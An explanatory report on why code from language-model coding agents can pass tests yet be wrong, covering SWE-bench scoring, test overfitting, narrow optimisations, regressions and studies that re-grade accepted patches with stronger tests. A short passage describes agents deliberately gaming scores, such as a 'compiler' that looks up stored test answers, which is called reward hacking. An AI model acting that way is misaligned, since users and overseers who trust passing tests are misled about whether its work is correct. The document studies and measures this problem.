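# Reliability of code written by language models: narrow optimisations, overfitting to benchmarks and correctness regressions

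## How generated code is written, tested and scored

Code written by a language model is reliable if it does what it should on every input it will meet, including untested ones. Much of this code comes from coding agents, which are language models that read a codebase, edit its files, run commands and tests, and revise their work in a loop. An agent usually works towards something measurable, such as passing a set of tests or reducing running time, and the measure covers only some of the cases that matter. This can lead to three faults, all of which human programmers also commit. Test overfitting produces code that passes the tests used to select it but is wrong on other inputs. A narrow optimisation speeds up only the reported or measured cases and misses others it should cover. A correctness regression is behaviour that was right before a change and is wrong after it.

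The volume of such code has grown quickly. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still have to approve it. On GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, roughly a fifth of sampled public contributions carried an agent's mark by the end of October 2026, according to Amplifying's *Agent Trends*. The tasks have become longer too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Without human help, though, its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 13% in March, by company estimates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI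 Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). As more code arrives in pieces of that size, projects have to rely more on passing tests in place of human review.

### The agent's loop

A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, turns some of that text into actions by running commands or changing files, and returns the output to the model. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a simple scaffold on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, about a widely used test of agents. The model takes one action at a time and receives the output before taking the next. It has a command line, a tool for viewing and editing files, and a tool for applying patches (sets of changes to existing code).

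Given a bug report, an agent typically searches the codebase for the function at fault, writes a short script that reproduces the failure, edits the function and runs the project's tests. If some fail, it reads the error messages and edits again. Once they pass, it submits the patch. If the task is to make a program faster, the agent uses running times instead of test results to guide its edits. It times the program, changes the code, times it again and keeps any change that made it faster. A run can also end because the agent has reached a usage limit. Epoch AI limits how much text a model may process, and a model that exceeds the limit must submit its code as it stands, though this rarely happens.

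A score measures the model and its scaffold together, and the scaffold affects it a good deal. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7, whose score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold.

What the agent can see while it works matters even more for reliability. Visible tests are those the agent can read or run, while hidden tests are kept from it and used only to judge the finished code. An agent can keep revising its code until a visible test passes, so passing one is weaker evidence that the code is correct than passing a hidden test. Epoch AI therefore cuts off network access and deletes the project history after the bug report, which contains the human solution. It also tells the model not to change the tests. This is partly for fairness to the model, because the project's own tests will grade the patch, and a sensible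 reorganisation that renames a function would fail them.

### What a passing test establishes

A test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the test's author expects. A project's test suite is the full set of its tests, and may contain thousands. Most tests check a single example, so a pass shows only that the code gave the expected answer on that example.

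A function that decides whether a year is a leap year shows how far apart passing and being right can be. In the Gregorian calendar a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years count only if they are divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, and 2100 will not be. Suppose an agent writes this, where the percent sign gives the remainder after division:

```python
def is_leap(year):
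    return year % 4 == 0
```

The test suite checks that 2023 is not a leap year and that 2024 and 2000 are. The function passes all three tests but gets three years in every 400 wrong, including 2100. The test for 2000 does not catch this error, even though 2000 is a century year, because the function and the full rule agree on century years divisible by 400.

This is called test overfitting. In statistics, a model overfits when it follows its sample so closely that it does badly on new data, and here the three tests are the sample. The term applies whether the agent misremembered the calendar, stopped at the first version that passed, or deliberately wrote something to satisfy the three tests. In each case, a user who looks up 2100 gets the same wrong answer. Testing more years would help, but testing theory explains why no finite list of years can by itself show that the code is correct.

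Now let the function start out correct:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A user asks an agent to make the leap-year function accept years typed as text, such as "2024". The agent rewrites the function to convert text into numbers and, while tidying up, simplifies the condition to divisibility by 4. The new feature works and the three old tests still pass, but the function now gives the wrong answer for 2100. Because it gave the right answer before the change, this is a correctness regression. The faulty condition is the same as in the earlier example, but here other programs may already depend on the correct answer, and their authors have no reason to check it again. Finding a regression requires a record of the earlier behaviour, and in most projects that record is mainly the test suite.

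### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Projects on GitHub take in changes through pull requests, which are patches submitted for the project's maintainers to review and merge or reject. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned old pull requests into a set of tasks for language models, and much of the later evidence on faulty patches builds on their design.

SWE-bench draws its tasks from some 93,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the algebra system SymPy. Of these, 11,407 had been merged by maintainers, resolved a reported issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. The tests in those files were run before and after the human change, and the benchmark includes only candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. It also excludes tasks whose tests call a function that the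 human patch introduced, because nobody could guess the function's name from the issue, which leaves 2,294 tasks.

For each task the model receives the issue text and the codebase as it stood before the human change. It does not receive the reference fix, the human-written patch that the project accepted, or the new and altered tests that came with it. Scoring then goes as follows:

1. The grading program restores the old codebase and installs it.
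2. It adds the human-written tests.
3. It applies the model's patch.
4. It runs the test files and compares each result with the result that the reference fix produced.

The patch is scored on two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix, check whether the patch solves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the reference fix, check whether the patch has broken anything. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and a test that fails to run counts as failed.

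The leap-year function would make a small SWE-bench task. In the issue, a user reports that the function treats 2100 as a leap year. The reference fix adds the century rule and a test for 2100, which becomes the fail-to-pass test. The tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 are pass-to-pass. A patch with the full rule resolves the task. A patch that excludes every century year gets 2100 right but breaks 2000, so it fails a pass-to-pass test. A third patch adds one line that excludes only 2100. It passes all four tests and counts as resolving the task, although the function is still wrong for 1900 and 2200.

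A real task's tests determine how much room it leaves for the third kind of patch. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, in a codebase of nearly 400,000 lines. At least half the tasks therefore check the fix itself with a single test. More tests check for breakage, but they come only from the test files that the human contributor edited, as Brand and Denain point out, so a patch can break a feature whose tests are in another file and still count as resolved.

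Jimenez and colleagues also classified the failed patches. They call a patch "Breaking Resolved" if it passes every fail-to-pass test but fails some pass-to-pass test, and "Regression" if it passes no fail-to-pass test and also fails some pass-to-pass test. Both are correctness regressions in the ordinary sense. Most of the failed patches in their 2023 runs did not pass any fail-to-pass test, and between 30% and 40% of those also broke existing behaviour. The models of the time were weak, and each wrote its patch in one go from the issue and a selection of files. Claude 2, the best of them in that setting, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

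Most scores in later work are for SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. Ninety-three software developers vetted the tasks, three to each, checking that the issue was clear and the tests were fair. They estimated that an experienced engineer who knows the codebase would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. The benchmark therefore mainly measures small bug fixes in well-known projects. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed", and later re-grading found that some of the patches it had accepted were wrong.

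### Two meanings of "benchmark"

SWE-bench is a capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that people use to score models or agents. Programmers also use "benchmark" in an older sense, for a program they run to measure its time or memory use, called a performance workload here. The two are easy to confuse because a capability benchmark can be made up of performance workloads, where the agent has to speed up some code in each task and is scored on the measured running time.

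A model or its scaffold can overfit to a capability benchmark. A developer may train a model on text that includes the tasks and their solutions, or adjust a scaffold until its score on those tasks rises, and the gain may not carry over to other work. Brand and Denain rate this risk as high for SWE-bench Verified because all of its code is public, Django alone supplies nearly half the tasks, and five projects supply more than 80%. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of memorised solutions by comparing older tasks with tasks from that year. When given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. The small difference is mildly reassuring about Claude 2, but it offers little reassurance about models trained after the tasks were published.

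A program can fit a performance workload too closely, and the usual result is a narrow optimisation. Suppose that the leap-year function is correct but slow, because it builds a full calendar for the year and counts the days. A user reports that it takes too long on a file of recent dates, and the workload calls the function a million times on years from 2000 to 2030. The agent stores the 31 answers in a table and has the function look there first. The measured time falls sharply, every test passes, and every answer is right, including the one for 2100. But a file of nineteenth-century dates takes slightly longer than before, because none of its years is in the table and the function still builds a calendar after each failed lookup. A change that makes a program run slower or use more resources on some workload is a performance regression, and this patch contains one even though it was scored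 as a large improvement. Replacing the calendar with three divisibility checks would have made the function fast for every year.

Correctness tests cannot expose the stored table, because it never gives a wrong answer. Someone has to time the function on years outside the table. Agents also write functions that are fast for every year but wrong for some. If an agent replaces the calendar's leap-year rule with divisibility by 4 alone, the function runs very fast and passes the tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000, but it gives the wrong answer for 2100.

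## Theory: why passing a finite set of checks does not show that code is correct

The faulty leap-year function passed its three tests because none of them used a year that it gets wrong. Basic probability theory shows how easily this happens and why it happens more often when an agent writes and discards many versions of a program.

### The chance that a wrong program passes

Let f be the intended function, which gives the right answer for every input, and let g be the program that somebody wrote. Inputs arrive with some distribution D, meaning that some come up more often than others. The program's error rate e is the probability that g and f disagree on an input drawn from D. A tester draws k inputs from D, independently of each other and of the program, and checks the program's answer on each. One test misses the error with probability 1 − e, so a wrong program passes all k tests with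 probability

(1 − e)^k

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a probability of 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, of passing 300 random tests. If a program is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, keeping its chance of passing near 5% takes about 3/e tests, which is three million for an error on one input in a million. Tests can rule out all errors only if they cover every input. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

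The same program can have different error rates for different users. The leap-year function that checks only divisibility by 4 is wrong on 0.75% of years if all 400 years in the calendar's cycle are equally likely, but it is never wrong for someone whose records run from 1901 to 2099. Passing tests on recent dates is therefore good evidence that the function handles recent dates correctly, but almost no evidence that it handles 1900 correctly.

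Now suppose that an agent produces 50 independent programs, each wrong on 1% of inputs. The chance that at least one passes all 300 tests is 1 − (1 − 0.049)^50, or about 92%. The tests still reject about 95% of such programs, but a user who sees only one that passed does not know that the agent produced 49 others.

### Where the independence assumptions fail

Test authors rarely choose inputs at random. A good author picks the awkward cases, and one test on the year 2100 is certain to catch an error that 300 random years would miss about 10% of the time. But a careless author may write twenty tests on years between 2000 and 2030, and the last nineteen add little to the first.

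Programs from one model are not independent either, since the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If all 50 candidates were the same program, the chance that at least one passes would stay at 4.9%. The 92% figure therefore assumes independent candidates. Similar candidates can also mislead, because their agreement looks like confirmation when they may all share the same error.

Model-generated tests may also share the error in the code they check. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) formally analyses a method of choosing among N candidates, in which a model generates tests for each candidate and every candidate runs against the whole pool. The analysis requires the pooled tests to be independent. A model can meet that condition by sampling each test separately, yet all the samples may rest on the same misreading of the task. In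 *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that a generated test can share the interpretation that produced the broken patch.

The formula fails most seriously when an agent revises the program against visible tests, because it requires the program to be finished before anyone draws the tests. Such revision can bring the chance of passing close to 100%, whatever the error rate. Wu and colleagues therefore hold that a test used in revision no longer counts as unseen validation, though it is still useful for catching later breakage.

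### How many of the passing programs are wrong

A user wants to know how likely a program is to be wrong, given that it passed. Bayes' rule answers this. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct and q the chance that a wrong candidate passes. If correct candidates always pass, the share of passing programs that are wrong is

(1 − p)q / [(1 − p)q + p]

Suppose 50 of 100 candidate programs are correct, and wrong ones pass the tests 20% of the time. Then all 50 correct programs and 10 wrong ones pass, so 17% of the passing programs are wrong. If revising against visible tests raises the pass rate of wrong programs to 80%, 40 wrong ones pass and the share rises to 44%. The share also depends on how many candidates are correct to begin with. If only 10 of the 100 are correct and wrong ones pass 20% of the time, 64% of the passing programs are wrong.

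The rise to 44% is too pessimistic because it assumes that revision never corrects a wrong program, whereas revision also corrects some. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured a much smaller rise, from 21.8% to 25.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Tests are also useful in this calculation, since they removed 40 of the 50 wrong programs in the first case. In the experiments in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote ten programs and ten test suites for each of 143 quantum-computing tasks. A program picked at random was correct 42% of the time. Picking by the share of tests passed raised this to 54%.

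If an agent keeps generating programs until one passes the checks, its accuracy on a task cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) therefore conclude in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a weak model cannot match a strong one, however many programs it generates, if the strong model's single attempt is right more often than the weak model's passing attempts. They found such cases on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, by checking passing programs against a much larger test suite.

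Across many tasks, the share of passing programs that are wrong even rises with the number of attempts. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of a project's tasks are easy and half are hard. On an easy task, each attempt is correct 90% of the time and wrong but passing 2% of the time. On a hard task, the figures are 1% and 5%. After one attempt per task, 7% of the passing programs are wrong. If the agent retries until every task has a passing program, 43% are wrong, because nearly all the programs that pass on later attempts come from hard tasks, where a wrong program that passes is five times as likely as a correct one. Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern in real runs.

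Whether to keep trying then depends on how much harm a hidden bug does. If the harm is four times the benefit of a correct program, accepting code that passes is worthwhile only while fewer than 20% of the accepted programs are wrong. At that ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even with free computation. The models were old versions of Llama 3.1 and Code Llama, so the number five should not carry over to current agents, but the ceiling still applies to any test suite that lets some wrong programs through.

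### The same selection effect in measured speed

Timing measurements are noisy, so choosing the fastest of many versions can favour a lucky measurement, just as choosing code that passes the tests can favour code with errors the tests miss. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent tries 120 changes that have no effect on speed, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 2%. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of 120 independent measurements will be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The agent keeps that change and reports a gain of about 5%, when the true gain is zero.

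This error is easy to find by timing the winning version again, since the new timing has fresh noise and, on average, shows no gain. Timing every version ten times and averaging would cut the noise to about 0.6% and the false gain to about 1.6%.

Repeated timing does not expose a narrow optimisation, however. The table of 31 stored years speeds up the workload of recent dates every time.

Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them to steer policy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A test suite run once on finished code is a fair measure of that code. But when an agent selects and edits code by its test results, the pass rate rises partly because the code improves and partly because it fits the tests more closely, and the pass rate alone cannot separate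 the two effects. Hidden tests can separate them, but only while nobody uses those tests to choose between versions of the code. If a team reports the hidden score after each attempt and keeps the best attempt, the code gradually becomes fitted to the hidden tests too.

### Program repair before language models

Researchers encountered this problem before language models could write useful patches. Automated repair tools of the early 2010s took a program with at least one failing test and searched for a change that made every test pass. GenProg, the best known, deleted statements or copied them from elsewhere in the program, concentrating on lines that the failing tests executed. It favoured and recombined the variants that passed more tests, and stopped when one passed them all or time ran out. RSRepair, also published as TrpAutoRepair, tried single edits at random.

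Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) cast doubt on the strong published results in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, after re-running and reading the patches from these two tools and a third, AE. They called a patch plausible if it gave correct outputs on every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the defect.

| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
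|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Two separate failures explain these numbers. More than half of the reported fixes did not give correct outputs even on the original test inputs. Some acceptance scripts had checked only that the program exited normally, not what it output. Wu and colleagues note that in the PHP tasks, the patched PHP interpreter was even part of the system that judged its own tests.

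The plausible patches that remained were mostly wrong because the tests checked too little. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. If a feature crashes on one test and no other test uses it, removing the feature makes the whole suite pass. Some of these deletions removed safety checks and created security vulnerabilities. To show how little the search contributed, Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, matching or beating all three tools.

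They then repaired the acceptance scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly, but it produced no patches. The stronger tests stopped the false passes but could not help GenProg generate a correct patch. Later work found that the edits it could make included a correct patch for only 3 of the 105 defects. In terms of Bayes' rule, p was close to zero, so almost any patch that passed was bound to be wrong.

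In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, with a design that later studies still use. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students submitted in an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites. An instructor wrote one from the assignment, and the researchers generated most of the other with KLEE, a tool that finds inputs to exercise every branch of a reference solution. GenProg and RSRepair searched for patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers graded the patches on the other suite.

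The median patch passed all the tests used to build it and 75% of the held-out ones. Patches built with fewer tests did worse. On programs that were nearly right, the tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. Students did not do better by a statistically significant margin, although they never saw the tests and learned only how many their code had passed. These were beginners' programs of about 20 lines, so the 75% is weak evidence about large projects, but the students' results show that code can overfit to tests even when people write it without seeing them.

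In one of their examples, a repair introduced a regression. A student's function for the median of three numbers failed when the first number was the largest and the second the smallest. GenProg, working this time from the KLEE tests, inserted a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six KLEE tests has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number is the median. The patched program therefore passed all six tests, but it returned 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, for which the student's version had correctly returned 6.

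Le, Thung and colleagues later found that repair tools that derive a patch by logical analysis of the code also overfit, so random search was not the cause. Unlike all these tools, today's agents receive a description of the task in words, which gives them information beyond the tests. But Martinez and Franch (2026) point out in *What's in a Benchmark?* that older repair benchmarks supplied a test that exposed the bug, while SWE-bench supplies none, as is usual when a user reports a fault. The agent has to write that test from its own reading of the issue.

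### Three causes of wrong code that passes

Sometimes the task is underspecified. A request for a leap-year function may not specify whether 1500 should count. That year was a leap year under the Julian calendar then in force, but not under the Gregorian rule. An agent can run a thousand of its own tests without learning which answer the user wants.

Menet and colleagues give this limit a mathematical form. They model an agent that revises its work over T rounds, choosing each program with the probability that it is the best one given what the agent has seen. Its average shortfall from a perfect solution is then at most

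β√(Γ/T) + Δ

Here β depends on how many programs the agent could write, and Γ on how uncertain it is about things it can learn by running code, such as how a library behaves. The part of the regret that depends on β and Γ shrinks over the rounds. The term Δ, which they call irreducible regret, is the loss from not knowing what the user meant, and test feedback cannot reduce it.

They estimated Δ by comparing an agent that saw the grading tests with one that had to write its own. The gap was about 31 percentage points on BigCodeBenchHard, whose tasks use many software libraries, and roughly zero on LeetCode puzzles, whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. On SWE-bench Verified it was 5.3 points. These figures probably overstate the ambiguity, because the agent that saw the grading tests could fit its code to them, and some models wrote such poor tests that they gained almost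 nothing from them. Clearer descriptions still helped. When the researchers added examples and an account of the tests to the quantum-computing tasks, the gain from ten rounds of revision rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

In accidental overfitting, the task is clear but the agent misses part of it, such as a century rule stated in the instructions. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of this problem, in which agents build features that work separately but do not share the state they need to work together. For example, a database might correctly join tables in one query and group rows in another, but fail on a query that does both.

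In deliberate exploitation, the agent recognises what the task requires but writes something else to get the score. The clearest case in SpecBench is a 2,900-line "compiler" that looks up stored answers to the test inputs.

The finished code often does not show what caused an error. A line that excludes only the year 2100 could come from an agent that misunderstood the bug report or from one that wrote it only to pass the test, and telling which requires a record of how the agent worked. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", so their term covers honest mistakes as well as cheating. The remedy depends on the cause. Asking the user resolves an ambiguous task, while independent tests expose a missed requirement. An agent that exploits its score must also be denied the means to do so.

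### Whether better models escape the problem

A capable model can use information beyond the tests to infer the task. It can recall the full leap-year rule and implement it from the name "is_leap" alone, and it can often infer from a bug report what the user would want in cases the report doesn't mention. On this view, the 2015 results describe tools that had no information about the task except the tests, and the problem fades as models get better at inferring intentions.

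Bayes' rule supports much of this objection. If 95% of a model's programs are correct before any testing, and wrong ones pass 20% of the time, only about 1% of its passing programs are wrong. Code can therefore be very reliable even with mediocre tests, but most of that reliability comes from the model. If only 10% of a model's programs are correct before testing, 64% of those that pass the same tests are wrong. A user who relies on a pass therefore also needs to know how good the model is at that kind of task.

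The evidence so far shows that stronger models reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Stroebl and colleagues found fewer false passes among stronger models, and the small gap on SWE-bench Verified suggests that real bug reports usually convey what the people filing them want. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden scores, though even the strongest kept one. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) challenge the objection most directly in *AgentSWE*. They asked recent models to build complete software agents from written requirements that stated what the hidden cases would test. Builds that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

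That last result is less decisive than it looks. Each build had only two visible cases, which covered a small part of the requirements. Many of the builds may also have been too hard, since even the best models averaged only 19.1 on the hidden cases. SpecBench has a milder version of the same weakness because its hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check separately, which probably makes the hidden tests harder.

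A better experiment would use tasks whose requirements are complete enough for independent readers to agree on the right answers. Researchers would write one large pool of tests from those requirements and split it at random into visible and hidden halves, so that a model that only lacked skill would fail both halves about equally. Successive models would attempt the same tasks, including long ones. Some runs would submit their first version, and others would revise it many times against the visible tests. If the objection is right, the share of programs that pass every visible test but fail a hidden one should fall towards zero with each generation of models and not grow with revision. If that share levels off above zero, or grows the longer an agent revises, then understanding the user's intention is not enough to stop agents from fitting their code to the tests.

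## Experiments that re-grade bug fixes with stronger tests

The SWE-bench leaderboard publishes most of the patches behind its scores, so researchers can re-grade accepted patches with stronger tests and count how many fail, without rerunning any agent. Wu and colleagues point out that because the patches stay fixed, extra tests can lower a score but cannot raise it. The new tests may reject correct patches, so a lower score does not prove that the original tests were too weak.

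Every new test also needs an expected answer, which in most of these experiments comes from the reference fix. The researchers run the same test with the reference fix and with the agent's patch, and treat a difference in results as a sign that the patch is wrong. This works well when the bug report makes clear what the answer should be, but poorly when the author of the reference fix made an arbitrary choice.

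Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, applied this design to HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Their tool, EvalPlus, collected inputs from a language model, altered them to produce many more, and took the expected answers from a reference solution. The larger test suite exposed a good deal of wrong code that had passed the original tests. Each HumanEval exercise is a single function, so trying another input is easy. In a large project, a test may first have to set up a database or build several objects, and researchers took until 2025 to produce stronger tests for SWE-bench.

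### A patch that passed, then failed

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, give an example from seaborn, a Python plotting library. The issue asks that PolyFit, which fits a curve to data points, should cope with missing values. An agent from IBM submitted a patch that begins, in simplified form, like this:

```python
x = data["x"].dropna()
y = data["y"].dropna()
if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError("x and y differ in length")
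```

The patch calls `dropna`, which removes the missing values from a column. In the benchmark's test, both columns have the same number of missing values, so they remain equal in length and the patch fits the curve and passes. The added test has missing values only in x, so the columns end up with different lengths and the patch stops with an error. The reference fix handles this data correctly.

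The patch also contains a worse fault that neither test would catch. Suppose x is missing from the second of five data points and y is missing from the fourth. Four values remain in each column, so the length check passes. But the function pairs the remaining values by position, so it matches the third point's x with the second point's y. It then draws a curve through points that are not in the data, without warning. Removing every point that lacks either value would have avoided both faults.

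### What stronger tests found on SWE-bench

UTBoost looks for such cases by giving GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the codebase. The model picks where to add a new test and writes many versions of it. When an accepted patch and the reference fix behave differently on a new test, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were inadequate. The researchers applied this method to the December 2024 leaderboards and found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 patches accepted on those tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests. This rate covers only tasks already known to have weak tests, so it does not describe the whole benchmark.

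They also found a fault in the grading program, which reads test results from a text log. When a result ran over two lines, the program could mistake the test's description for its name. After this was fixed, 79 previously accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified failed, nearly as many as failed the new tests. Together, the new tests and the fix ruled out 169 patches but changed the scores only slightly. The leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the second-place agent.

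An easier check uses only existing tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human contributor edited, so Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the developers' tests instead. They examined 877 accepted patches that three tools from late 2024 had written for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference fix passes. In one patch, a rewritten Django function encoded session data in a form that the existing decoding function could not read. Counting such patches as failures lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

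The same researchers then built PatchDiff, which shows a model both patches and asks for a test that one passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and running all the developers' tests had missed 215 of these. A difference in behaviour can be harmless, so the researchers read 77 of the 260 patches closely:

- 22 were wrong. Half of these fixed the reported bug but broke something else.
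- 4 were correct.
- 51 could have been either, because the issue did not settle what the program should do.

One undecided patch concerns Matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed when users saved certain figures to a file. The agent's patch stops the crash, but a reloaded figure loses its link to the window that displayed it. The reference fix keeps that link available. The person who reported the issue asked only for the crash to stop, so the report doesn't establish whether the link matters.

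Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate from the 22 certain errors that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. The range is wide mainly because of vague bug reports, and more tests would not narrow it.

The largest re-grading is Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, which covers 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified up to December 2025. It strengthens the tests for each task in four steps:

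1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference fix and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the reference fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. A program analysis finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it. GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that no test has run.
3. GPT-5 writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass the original tests. Three model judges vote on whether each one concerns the issue and really behaves differently from the reference fix.
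4. For each wrong patch that also passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test to reject it. If a patch equivalent to the reference fix fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

The deliberately wrong patches expose behaviour that the existing tests don't check. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, a file reader should accept the marker "NO" in any mixture of capital and small letters. GPT-5 wrote a patch that accepts only "NO" and "no", the two forms in the existing tests. The tests run every relevant line and pass, but the reader still fails on a file containing "No".

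The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%), including at least one accepted patch on half the tasks. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The leading submission, an agent called TRAE with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 submissions changed rank, but the new order resembled the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean no change).

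UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. The measured share of wrong patches therefore depends heavily on how hard researchers look for errors, and also on what they look for. In SWE-ABS, the tests from the first step rejected accepted patches on 190 tasks. Running every relevant line raised this to 198, and writing tests against deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

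Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. The researchers also used stronger tests to re-grade fixes for 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger changes in several programming languages. The best agent had solved only 45.9% of that benchmark, yet the stronger tests lowered scores on the sample by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

Two of the researchers also read 100 of the rejected patches to find their faults. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Wrong data types accounted for 7, mishandled boundary cases for 6, and the remaining 5 included a single off-by-one error. In a typical logic error, the agent's patch was meant to make Django show its "Save as new" button to users who may add records, but it showed the button only to users who may both add and change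 them. The original tests did not include a user who could add and view records but not change them.

Most of these errors concern what the program should do, and the code is competently written, so a quick reading could miss them. But the researchers sorted the patches by type of error and had no category for patches that were correct after all, so they could not tell how many of the 2,184 rejections were mistaken.

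### Tests that a model writes from the bug report

These studies used the reference fix to write their tests, but in practice an agent usually has only the bug report. Ahmed and colleagues measured how well a test written from the report predicts the results of the hidden tests, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one existing tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the bug report and the unpatched code, both using the same model.

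Before any revision, 229 of the 449 patches with Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the test the model had generated, but 50 of those (22%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 176 patches passed the model's own test, and 58 of those (33%) failed the hidden tests.

The patches that had failed their generated test went through up to 15 rounds of revision. In each round, the model was given the test, the code and the error messages, decided whether the test or the code was at fault, and edited the faulty one. The loop stopped once the test failed on the old code and passed on the new. Of the 220 Claude patches that entered the loop, 22 met this condition, but 14 of those 22 failed the hidden tests.

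Patches that passed after revision were correct 36% of the time, compared with 78% for those that passed at the first attempt. Revision may not fully explain the difference, because the loop received only the tasks on which the first patch had failed, and these were probably harder. The loop produced a net gain of five solved tasks, not eight, because one of the eight successful patches had already passed the hidden tests before revision, and revision broke two other patches that had been correct.

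The model also relied too heavily on the tests. In 18 of the 22 cases it edited only the code, although the test it had written could have been wrong. When the researchers withheld the test and told the model only whether its code had passed, 18 patches passed, but 13 of them failed the separate hidden tests. These numbers are too small to rank the two methods, but withholding the test did not prevent overfitting.

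In another experiment, the researchers gave each model the benchmark's hidden tests for the issue and let it revise its patch against them. Among patches that passed those tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke existing behaviour covered by other tests.

Filtering patches with generated tests can also discard correct ones. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on the benchmark SWT-Bench that kept only patches that passed a generated test. By the benchmark's standard, 47.8% of the kept patches were correct, but the filter discarded four-fifths of the correct patches.

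### Tests that reject correct patches

A test can require something that the task never mentioned. SWE-ABS gives an example from pytest, a Python testing tool that crashed when displaying certain binary values. The reference fix displays them safely and cuts the text off at 42 characters. GPT-5 wrote a test that requires this limit, so it would reject a correct fix that allowed 240 characters, the default of the function involved.

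The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with this fault, even though two of the four steps were meant to prevent it. They corrected the tests before reporting their main results. Without those 53 tasks, the strengthened tests reject 1,683 patches instead of 2,184, and scores fall by an average of 11.2 points instead of 14.6. Wu and colleagues stress that 53 is the number of tasks with faulty tests, and that it doesn't measure how many correct patches those tests rejected.

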